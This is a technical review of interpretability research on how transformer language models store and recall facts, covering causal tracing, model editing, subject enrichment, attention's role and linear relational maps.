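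Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, and that an edit at one layer can override what several earlier or later layers contribute. They didn't test the idea, and they point out a problem with it. Later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues had relied on a finding that reordering layers does little harm, so the two groups disagree about how interchangeable layers are.

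Results are mixed for masked diffusion models, a different kind of language model that starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using text on both sides. Park and Jo recently traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and used MEMIT to edit each run of four neighboring layers at the last subject token. The Spearman rank correlation between the tracing and editing results, which is 1 when both rank the layers in the same order, was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream.

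Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on switching off MLP layers, each agreed with tracing at 0.98 in Dream, so a faulty trace doesn't explain Dream's low value. Its tracing effect falls after the early and middle layers, but edits keep working in much later layers. LLaDA's high value is consistent with Hase and colleagues' results because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts. On average, a layer can matter more and be easier to edit even if tracing doesn't show which layer suits a particular fact.

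Edits can also work better at a token position other than the one with the largest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model built from GPT-2 medium, the largest tracing effect was at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

### What a successful edit proves

Many studies check a location by changing something there and seeing whether the model's behavior changes as expected, as Dai and colleagues did with knowledge neurons and Meng and colleagues did with ROME. Hase and colleagues object that such checks don't test whether the same change would work elsewhere. Since ROME succeeds at nearly every layer of GPT-J, its success at layer 6 can't show that layer 6 is special. Meng and colleagues did compare layers in a sweep, but only for averages.

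Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthened the objection by searching for the best possible edit at each location. In an example where editing had seemed to strongly support a particular location, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as aligning the whole model. They studied truthfulness, which may be spread more widely through the model than a single fact. But for facts too, if a search can find edits that work at any location, a successful edit at one location is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

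*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu and colleagues, 2024) applied fact-editing methods to grammar and found that they could also change some grammatical behavior, such as agreement between a determiner and its noun. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store complex patterns but these don't amount to knowledge. The experiment undermines the idea that a successful edit identifies a special store for facts. It is weaker evidence against the key-value account, which is compatible with MLP layers storing more than facts.

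An edited fact can also behave differently from a learned one. When Benz and colleagues prompted GPT-2 XL with "Elon Musk was born in", a token related to South Africa ("Cape") first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top token from layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the old value where it was stored, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single case, and ROME optimizes its new value to produce a confident answer, which might by itself make the answer emerge earlier. Still, the result fits the idea that the edit adds a stronger signal on a different route.

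### Requirements for a localization claim

Anyone claiming that a group of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL stores the Space Needle's location should first show that the model has learned the fact. The model should output "Seattle" for several wordings of the prompt, including some without "downtown", but not when an invented tower replaces the Space Needle.

If certain layers store a fact, they should affect the answer when the experimenter replaces the subject with another, such as a different landmark, and not only when noise hides the subject. Switching those layers off in an ordinary run should also make the model less likely to give the correct answer. Studies that report results for windows of layers should report results for single layers too. If the claim concerns one direction in an activation, patching the whole activation should also have an effect.

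Removing the supposed store should make the model unable to give the Space Needle's location in completions, open questions and multiple choice, even when it reasons before answering. The model should still answer correctly that the Space Needle is a tower and that other landmarks are in Seattle. An equally thorough search among the same number of randomly chosen components should fail to produce this result. Without that comparison, success may only show that the search is powerful.

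All of these tests perturb a fully trained model. A more direct test would use a model with public training checkpoints, such as OLMo. If a fact is stored in particular weights, resetting them to their values from just before the model learned it should remove the fact, while resetting the same number of weights elsewhere should not.

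## How the subject's representation gathers attributes

When a prompt begins with "Iron Man", the vectors at the name's tokens can't depend on the text that follows. Geva and colleagues took GPT-2 XL's vector at the last token of the name, after layer 40 of 48, and projected it onto the vocabulary. The high-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". For the American football player Joe Montana, the high-scoring tokens in GPT-J after layer 22 of 28 included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

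Geva and colleagues call this build-up subject enrichment. It differs from recalling a fact, which means producing one object for one relation, because the vector gathers many attributes and any one prompt uses only a few of them. The model selects the requested attribute in a later step, mostly through attention.

Enrichment takes many layers. For the retired ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2 XL's top tokens after layer 25 included "Jr", "era" and "Architects". After layer 35 they included "Hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Canucks". Messier played for the Rangers and the Canucks, but the list also included "Islanders" and "Leafs", teams he never played for. The vector for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, gave high scores to "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". So enrichment gathers words associated with the subject, some of which would be wrong answers to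 a question about it.

### The attributes rate

To measure enrichment without human judges, Geva and colleagues compared the projected tokens with Wikipedia. For each subject, they retrieved 100 paragraphs with a keyword search and kept those that contained the exact name in their text or title, which left 58 per subject on average for GPT-2 XL and 54 for GPT-J. They split the paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and anything shorter than three characters. The remaining set *A* contained about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL and 1,070 for GPT-J. If *T* is the set of the 50 highest-scoring tokens in a projection, the attributes rate is

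$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A|}{|T|} \times 100\%$$

Fifty tokens picked at random from the vocabulary would include about one from the set, a rate of roughly 2%.

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, or about 25 of the 50 tokens. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher at this position than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. The static embeddings of the subject's tokens had much lower rates.

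| Vector projected onto the vocabulary | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding of the subject's tokens | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single token embedding | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Last subject token, upper layers | near 50% | near 50% |

The second row shows that part of a name can already point to some attributes. For example, the embedding of "Roman" in "Roman Republic" probably lies close to that of "Rome". But the rate for the embeddings is well below the rate in the upper layers, so the layers in between must add the rest.

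### Switching off MLP and attention layers

To find out which layers add the attributes, Geva and colleagues used sublayer knockout. They zeroed the outputs of either ten consecutive MLP layers or ten consecutive attention layers at the last subject token, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early MLP layers reduced the rate by about 88% on average relative to the intact model, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The results were similar in GPT-J.

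As with any ablation, some of the 88% could be general damage. Enrichment may still need attention, even though zeroing attention had a smaller effect. The vector at "le" needs information from "Space" to represent the Space Needle, and attention layers outside the zeroed block can still supply it.

Geva and colleagues also looked at the value vectors that contributed most to these MLP outputs in the first 20 layers. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, one in layer 4 promoted "violin", "opera" and "composer". For the English footballer Mark Walters, one in layer 10 promoted "striker" and "midfielder" but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports. For Beats Music, one in layer 20 promoted "Apple", the company's owner, along with "iPod" and "software". The researchers picked these examples by hand and didn't measure how common such cases are.

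Most of these neurons seem to respond to a category of subject. A model that only recognized Bernstein as a musician could still promote many words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about him, so a high attributes rate doesn't show that the model has retrieved facts specific to him. One could check by scoring the tokens projected from his representation against words from another composer's Wikipedia paragraphs. Later work has directly studied the separate question of whether single neurons recognize particular names.

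*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) also supports a role for early MLP layers. It studied questions with several correct answers, such as the cities of a country, in models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Early MLP layers mattered at the subject token, and attention in the middle layers mattered at the end of the prompt. In Qwen models, however, Choe and colleagues found that early attention also contributes heavily.

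*Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared subjects presented as text with subjects presented as pictures. In every language model it tested, early MLP and attention layers were important at the tokens of the subject's name. LLaVA-style models, which connect an image encoder to an existing language model, didn't use these layers when the subject was a picture, although their underlying language models used them for text. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used them for both. This fits the key-value account, in which early MLP layers can supply attributes only if the subject reaches them in a form that matches their keys.

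### What the attributes rate misses

Vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers, so the attributes rate could rise because attributes that were already present become easier to read. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate.

In those last layers, the projection also tends to favor words that could come right after the subject's name. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which reuses the measure, notes that the original study takes the final layer's vector after layer normalization, so its projection at the last subject token is essentially the model's prediction of the next word. The list for "Iron Man" also included "3" and "2", probably from the titles of the sequels. The measure ignores numbers this short, but the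 same tendency can affect other tokens. A birthplace that rarely comes right after a name could be missing from the top 50 even if the vector contains it.

The correct answer usually ranks far down the list. Geva and colleagues examined cases in which an attention layer's output at the end of the prompt had the answer as its top token. In these cases, the answer's average rank in the subject's projection was 999.5. A few answers ranked very far down can raise this average, but it suggests that the top 50 tokens often leave out the attribute the model goes on to use. Conversely, many tokens in the top 50 may have no effect on any answer.

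In a second intervention, Geva and colleagues tested whether enrichment matters for the answer by replacing the enriched subject vectors in later attention layers with the subject's vectors from early layers. The share of prompts in which attention produced the answer as its top token fell by up to 50%. The enriched vectors therefore contain something that attention uses, whether or not it shows up as a word in the projection. But attention still produced many answers without them, so enrichment can't be the only source.

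### No layer at which the representation is complete

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) conclude in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* that Microsoft's Phi-2 builds the subject's representation in a smooth, iterative process spread over many layers. They looked for a layer after which the representation is finished, which a single lookup should produce, and found none. When they compared the vector at the last token of a name with the outputs of the individual attention and MLP layers, no layer stood out. They also zeroed one attention or MLP block at a time and measured how similar the resulting vector was to the original. Only zeroing blocks in the first layer had an effect.

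This is compatible with Geva and colleagues' results because they zeroed ten layers at a time. If ten layers each add a little, removing one should do little damage. Meng and colleagues also found almost no effect when they restored a single MLP layer.

Cosine similarity is also a coarse measure of what a vector loses when a layer is removed. If the vector has length 10 without the layer, and the layer adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it, the cosine similarity between the vectors with and without the addition is 10/√101, or about 0.995. The layer looks unimportant by this measure, but its addition could be exactly the direction that a later attention head uses to find "Seattle".

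The result counts against any version of the account in which one layer completes the subject's representation. *SCAN* (2026) describes the early stage differently. It found that the sparse features important for a fact are concentrated in shallow layers at the last subject token, where it says the MLP layers represent and stabilize the subject's identity. Identifying the subject and adding its attributes may be partly the same computation.

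Morand and colleagues also tested whether the last token's vector contains the full name. For each layer, they trained one vector that prompts the model to write out the name a representation came from. Without the surrounding text, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, with the best results from middle layers. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences. It reproduced 93% of names when it could copy from the text, so the last token's vector often lacks the full spelling.

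When Phi-2 failed to reproduce "Rangoon", it wrote "Yangon", another name for the same city. For the Norwegian biathlete Ole Einar Bjørndalen, it wrote the name of the Norwegian cross-country skier Bjørn Dæhlie, apparently keeping the person's nationality and type of sport but losing the name. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens improved spelling but made it harder to decode relations such as a landmark's country. Both results suggest that the last token holds the subject's attributes more reliably than the spelling of its name.

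### What the training text must supply

Name frequency in the training text mattered more for this spelling test than name length. But frequency isn't enough for attributes to attach to a name, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed with invented people in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They gave 100,000 people random names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, along with the city of each employer's headquarters. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of everyone, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested whether they could answer the same kinds of question about the other half.

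When each person had one biography with its six sentences in a fixed order, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the training text with over 99% accuracy but answered few questions correctly. This result depended on how varied the training text was.

| Biographies of each person in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
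| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

This happens because the model is trained to predict the employer at the place where it appears in the text. With a fixed order, the birth date, birth city, university and major always come before the employer, so the model can learn to predict it from the whole combination and never has to produce it from the name alone. Once the sentences are shuffled and reworded, the name is the only cue that reliably comes before the employer.

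Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by training linear classifiers on the model's last layer. For a model trained on one biography per person, with attributes in a fixed order, a classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the token just before the employer, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. For a model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% for all six attributes before any of them had appeared. When they gave the model only a name, the classifiers' accuracy closely tracked how well the fine-tuned model answered questions.

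Attributes can attach to something other than the person's name. For example, the employer determines its city, so a model that has already read the employer doesn't need the name to predict the city. Models did worst on questions about this city.

A model can recall facts about a person without varied text about that person if it has seen varied text about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. So a model can learn from some names how to attach attributes to names in general, which may help real models recall facts about obscure subjects. The celebrities' biographies had to be similar in form to the original people's, though. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and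 books didn't help.

These experiments used small models and artificial text. The classifiers also used only the last layer's output, so they show that an attribute is available at the name but not which layers added it.

### The plateau before facts are learned

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow learning over time. They trained an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and tested it on wordings it hadn't seen for each person. Their baseline was the best loss possible without knowing anything about individuals, which equals the entropy of the attribute's distribution:

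$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

If birthplaces were spread evenly over 200 cities, this loss would be ln 200, or about 5.3. A model can score below *H* only if it has learned something about particular people.

The model reached this baseline quickly by learning how common each attribute was. Its loss then plateaued for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals, and the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

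Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was still learning where to attend during the plateau. To test this, they trained a second model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns with ones saved from another model at several points in training. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training made learning slower than patterns from before training, probably because they put most weight on words for the type of attribute and little on the name.

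Enrichment would have to wait until attention heads that read from the name have formed, because the MLP layers at the last name token can learn an attribute only if an error signal reaches them. The error arises later in the text, where the model predicts the birthplace, and only those heads can carry it back to the name. Before the heads form, the error spreads over irrelevant tokens, and the MLP layers get little information about which attribute to store for which person.

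Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau by making some people appear more often than others. Training first on a subset of people and then on everyone worked better still, and the model ended up with more facts. But if the subset was too small, the model overfitted.

As soon as the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began giving confident but wrong attributes for people it had never seen, though with less confidence than for known people. This may happen because an unfamiliar name partly matches the keys for familiar names, but Zucchet and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

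Fine-tuning the model on new people quickly destroyed much of its knowledge of the old ones, before it learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly helped. The attention patterns barely changed, and a network with one hidden layer and no attention showed the same kind of forgetting on a simple association task. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute most of the forgetting to damage to the associations stored in MLP layers.

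## How attention selects the attribute that was asked for

To answer at "downtown", the model needs attention to bring information from the enriched vector at "le". Geva and colleagues looked for the layers where this happens by blocking attention and measuring how much worse the answer became.

### Attention knockout

An attention head computes a raw score for each position it can see, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. Attention knockout sets the raw score of a chosen position to minus infinity in every head of a layer, so its weight becomes zero. Suppose a head at "downtown" gives a weight of 0.5 to "le", 0.3 to "The" and 0.2 to "downtown" itself. Blocking "le" removes what the head read from the name and also raises the weights on "The" and "downtown" to 0.6 and 0.4.

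Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reaches the last position first (relation propagation), and information about the subject follows. They blocked attention from the last position in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because neighboring layers can carry the same information when only one is blocked. Blocking attention to the tokens outside the subject's name, which express the relation, lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, and the critical layers for this were higher in the network. When the researchers blocked only one layer of GPT-2 XL at a time, cutting off the relation made no clear difference, so several layers probably share that step.

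Some of the loss is unrelated to facts, because blocking the first token of the prompt hurts the prediction in these models whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the subject lowered the prediction's probability by at most 40% instead of 60%, although the two peaks stayed in the same order. The method also can't detect information that moved between tokens before the blocked layers.

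Within the name, the last token matters most. The model usually still gave the answer when "downtown" could attend only to that token, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when "downtown" could attend only to an earlier token of the name.

### Extraction events

Knockout shows when the last position depends on the subject, but not what information attention moves there. If attention fetches the answer itself, the answer should appear in the attention layer's output at the last position. Geva and colleagues projected that output onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction event whenever the top token was the model's final prediction.

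In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced an extraction event in 68.2% of queries, and at least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%. In some of the MLP cases, an earlier attention layer had already produced the answer. The answer usually ranks far down the subject's own projection, as the previous section noted, so attention does more than pass on the subject's most prominent word.

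The next table gives the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL when the last position could attend to only some of the prompt.

| What the last position could attend to | Queries with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4% |
| Only the subject's tokens | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject's tokens | 30.2% |
| Only the first token | 0% |

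The fourth row is surprising because attention still produced the answer in 30.2% of queries with the whole name hidden from the last position. Information from the name may have moved earlier to the words after it, and from there to the last position. The relation alone could also make the answer likely, since many of these CounterFact prompts allow a good guess.

Extraction also became rarer when later attention layers received the subject's early, unenriched vectors. Early vectors for the other tokens reduced the extraction rate less. The rate was 5% with bare embeddings at the non-subject positions and 59% with those positions' vectors from after the first layer. The words that express the relation need very few layers of processing before attention can use them, whereas the subject's name needs many.

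### Associations in the heads' own weights

An attention head could also supply a fact from its own weights. To look for such cases, Geva and colleagues used the projection method of Dar and colleagues on each head's matrix:

$$G^{\ell,h} = E\,W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\,E^{\top}$$

Each row of *E* is one token's embedding, so the matching row of *G* lists how much each word's score would rise if the head attended to that embedding. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten words for at least one token of the subject's name. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple".

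In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the queries, and their strongest mappings cover hundreds of associations, such as "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Finnish" with "Finland".

This complicates the claim that facts sit only in MLP layers. If a head's matrix links "iPod" to "Apple", an MLP layer needn't store that link, and editing the MLP layers would leave it in place. But many of the published mappings are associations between words rather than knowledge about a particular subject. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, the matching head maps "van" to "Amsterdam", which it would do for any name containing "van". Another head maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". The calculation is also approximate, because it uses the bare embedding, while a head in layer 37 reads the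 enriched vector. It would help to know how often the same lists contain a wrong answer of the right type, such as another Dutch city.

### What the question can change

Geva and colleagues describe the last position as querying the subject's representation for the requested attribute. The attention equation limits how this can work. The contribution that a head brings from "le" to "downtown" is

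$$A_{\text{downtown},\,\text{le}}^{\ell,h}\; x_{\text{le}}^{\ell-1}\, W_{OV}^{\ell,h}$$

The matrix is the same for every prompt, and the vector at "le" is the same for every question that begins with "The Space Needle", so the relation can change only *A*, a single number. One head can therefore only add more or less of the same mixture from that vector. It can't fetch the city for one question and the opening year for another.

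The question can select an attribute at this step only by changing which heads attend to the name. Heads that read cities would need higher weights when the prompt asks for a city, and heads that read dates would need lower ones. Otherwise, the heads write much the same attributes for every question, and other components make the requested one the model's answer. This argument doesn't cover prompts that state the relation before the subject, or information passed through the words after the name, because in both cases the vectors the heads read can depend on the question.

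### The additive account

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that recall mostly works in the second way. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each attention head directly contributed to each candidate answer's score, and split that contribution by the token the head had read from. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens supplied more than ten times as much of the correct answer's score as the relation's tokens, a relation head if the ratio was reversed, and a mixed head if it fell in between.

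- Subject heads bring over attributes of the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still raise "basketball".
- Relation heads raise many answers of the requested kind without favoring the right one. On the prompt about England's capital, the top words of one such head include "city", "London", "Paris" and "Delhi".
- Mixed heads read from both places. For the baseball player Mike Trout, one head adds 0.52 to the score of "baseball" from his name and 0.60 from the words "plays the sport of".
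- MLP layers at the last token also raise many answers of the requested kind. For the Eiffel Tower's country, the words they raise most include fragments of "Niger", "Burkina Faso" and "Georgia".

The right answer wins because it is the only candidate that every group raises. Take these invented scores for "The Space Needle is in downtown":

| Component | Seattle | tower | Chicago | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
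| Subject heads | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Only the mixed heads rank "Seattle" first, but the totals give it a softmax probability of 89% among these four words. Without the subject heads, "Seattle", "Chicago" and "Boston" tie at 6, with a probability of a third each. Without the relation heads and the MLP layers, "Seattle" and "tower" tie at 5, with a probability of 49% each.

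In Pythia-2.8b, the subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, the relation heads 24%, the mixed heads 27% and the MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the score. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution and measured how much this raised the loss (the model's prediction error).

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
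|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Every group of heads helps, but how much depends heavily on the relation. The subject heads' direct contribution matters little for sports, presumably because the mixed heads also extract the sport from the player's name.

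The model's next two predictions also fit this account. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", its top three predictions are "France", "Belgium" and "Paris", in that order. "Belgium" is the right kind of answer for the wrong subject, and "Paris" is the tower's city rather than its country. But "Paris" and "France" are so closely related that a head selecting the country might raise the scores of both.

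The evidence comes from a small set of prompts, mostly about common categories such as countries and sports. Chughtai and colleagues call the boundaries between the three head types somewhat arbitrary. They also found all three types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Extraction events don't distinguish selection from addition, because Geva and colleagues projected the output of an entire attention layer, which already sums its heads. A subject head whose top word is "tower" and a relation head whose top word is "Chicago" could together make "Seattle" the layer's top word, and this would count as an extraction event.

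The order of the two stages doesn't settle the matter either, because in the additive account relation heads could sit lower in the network than subject heads. Chughtai and colleagues examined three important heads of each type in more detail. The relation heads were in layers 13, 14 and 18, while two of the subject heads were in layer 17 and one was in layer 21.

A better test is to keep the subject fixed, change the question and measure how strongly each subject head attends to the subject's name. If the question selects the heads, their attention to the name should change with the question. Chughtai and colleagues tried this with Michael Jordan, using questions about his sport, country, language and other attributes. The subject heads attended substantially to his name whatever the question. One head in layer 17 attended more when the question was about a country or city, which fits the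 prediction, but the researchers found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries. They couldn't interpret the variation in other heads.

On this evidence, addition explains more of what Pythia-2.8b does than selection by attention. A stronger test would fix each head's attention to the name at its average over many questions and then run the prompt. If the model still answered "Seattle", it wouldn't need the question to steer attention, but it would if the answer changed to "tower" or "1962".

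Chughtai and colleagues also tested whether relation heads depend on the subject by swapping the outputs of the five most important ones between prompts about different subjects. For sports, performance didn't fall on average, and for countries one of two measures fell slightly. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, however, one relation head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's words. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the name, the head raised the same sports for every player. Information about the player's sport had apparently already moved to the word "sport", where the head picked it up. Larger models may therefore combine information about the subject and the relation before the last position, which neither simple account describes.

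*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which covers models from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, proposes a third account, in which the MLP layers have a different role. Certain heads move the subject itself, such as the name of a country, to the last position, and the MLP layer that follows makes their output stand out from that of the other heads. If this is right, the contribution of the MLP layers at the last position should depend on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found that the direct contribution of these layers hardly varied with the subject. For some relations, the layers did have a subject-dependent effect through later layers, which Chughtai and colleagues did not explain. The two proposals may each be right for different relations.

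### Reading the relation from individual heads

If separate heads handle the subject and the relation, each head's output should be more informative by itself than as part of a sum. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested this on three Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B. They had each model fill in a sentence's blanked-out subject and object, and recorded what each head wrote just before the object. They then trained a linear classifier on five examples of each of five relations and had it identify the relation from the recorded outputs.

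| What the classifier could read | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Each head's output, kept separate | 90–91% |
| The whole attention layer's output | 75–87% |
| Each head's output from the last token of the subject only | 65% |

Keeping the heads separate raises the score, and using only what they bring from the subject lowers it a lot. The additive account predicts this drop, because subject heads should write much the same thing for every relation. But the score is still 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, so these contributions contain some information about the relation. That information could come from the type of subject alone, without the relation affecting the heads, because a star is more likely than a politician to appear in a sentence about constellations.

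With 16 relations to choose from, the classifiers did much worse, and the results varied widely by relation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Relations were harder to identify when they had many possible objects or when their signal was spread over many heads. Popovič and Färber stress that these results explain the classifier's decisions and not the model's. A classifier can use a signal that the model ignores when choosing the object.

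### Recall in other languages

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced the same two stages in Llama-3.2-3B, using 2,862 facts across English and five other languages. They projected the vector at the last position onto the vocabulary at each layer. For "The official religion in Thailand is", relation propagation should first make "religion" the top word, and extraction should then replace it with "Buddhism". At layer 16, the relation's English word was the top word for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. English answers began to appear around layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, again more often for English prompts. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer usually appeared first and the Japanese one replaced it in the last layers.

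A visible relation word, such as "religion" at layer 16, fits either account. It could be a query for later heads, or it could be a relation head's contribution to the sum, since Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads raise the logits of "country" and "city" along with those of the names of countries and cities.

In 21.7% of the model's failures in other languages, the English answer appeared but the translation failed, and in the rest the English answer never ranked first. To help with retrieval, Lu and colleagues averaged the last position's activations over prompts that contained five worked examples, and added this average at layer 3 to prompts that had none. This increased both relation propagation and the number of correct English answers. A second vector, added at layer 21, improved the translation step. Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on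 average. Because the retrieval vector is the same for every relation, it can't carry the relation and may only signal that the task is to recall a fact. The study covered one model, and including the five examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors.

### Copying a name that is already in the prompt

The late layers that extract facts may also copy names from the prompt. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3-8B prompts that contain the answer, such as one that introduces Einstein as a friend and then asks for the friend's name. The model needs its weights only to find and copy the name. They zeroed some attention weights after the softmax, which left the others unchanged. In the earlier example, a head whose attention weight on "le" was zeroed would keep its other weights of 0.3 and 0.2.

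Two groups of layers in the second half of the 36-layer network did almost all of the copying, one around layer 20 and one near the end. Copying was weak around layer 24, and windows of layers in the first half couldn't copy the name at all. Upper-layer attention to a name is therefore not by itself evidence of factual recall, and a knockout that blocks it could remove the subject's identity along with its attributes.

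He and colleagues also blocked the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the last position attend to it. The model then often produced a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, it frequently gave an entirely wrong answer. For a list that contained a mouse and Nobel, it answered "Mouse" when asked for the person. In those two formats, the last position had stopped attending to the name in the late layers, and restoring its usual attention weights brought back nearly all the correct answers. The surrounding words can therefore influence which token late layers attend to. In factual recall, however, the candidate attributes share the vector at a single token, and an attention weight scales everything the head reads from that vector.

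## Relations as affine maps

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found that for about half of the relations they tested, one matrix and one added vector per relation reproduce the model's answer for most subjects. This holds even though the full path from subject to answer includes MLP layers, softmax functions and layer normalization, none of which is linear. What an attention head adds at the end of the prompt would be a linear function of the subject's vector if its attention weight were the same for every subject, because the head reads that vector through a fixed matrix.

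Let *s* be the residual stream at the last token of the subject after some layer, and let *o* be the residual stream at the last token of the prompt after the final layer. For a fixed relation *r*, such as "plays the instrument", the claim is that

$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

The same *W* and *b* should turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that predicts "trumpet" and the vector for Cat Stevens into one that predicts "guitar". A function of the form *W***x** + *b* is affine, and without *b* it would be linear.

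The idea comes from Paccanaro and Hinton, who proposed linear relational embeddings around 2000. Their system learned from triples to represent each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the subject's vector by the matrix gives the object's vector. Hernandez and colleagues kept the name, usually shortened to LRE, but added *b*. They derived *W* and *b* from the computation of an existing language model, without training anything new.

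### Building the map from derivatives

Let *F*(*s*) be the model's actual computation from *s* to *o* on a prompt that expresses the relation. Near one particular subject vector *s*₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \big(F(s_0) - J s_0\big)$$

Here *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how fast each coordinate of *o* changes with each coordinate of *s*. Hernandez and colleagues average over eight subjects:

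$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven subject-object pairs as examples, which makes the model more likely to give the right kind of answer.

This *W* underestimates how much the output changes between subjects. The actual change was about 2.5 times the predicted one for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for capital cities. Hernandez and colleagues blame layer normalization, which doesn't pass on changes in a vector's length. They therefore multiply *W* by a constant β, which they set once per model (2.25 for GPT-J):

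$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different *b*, in which β also multiplies the term *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. The formula then splits into a part that is the same for every subject and a part that isn't:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i F(s_i) + \beta\,\frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i(s - s_i)$$

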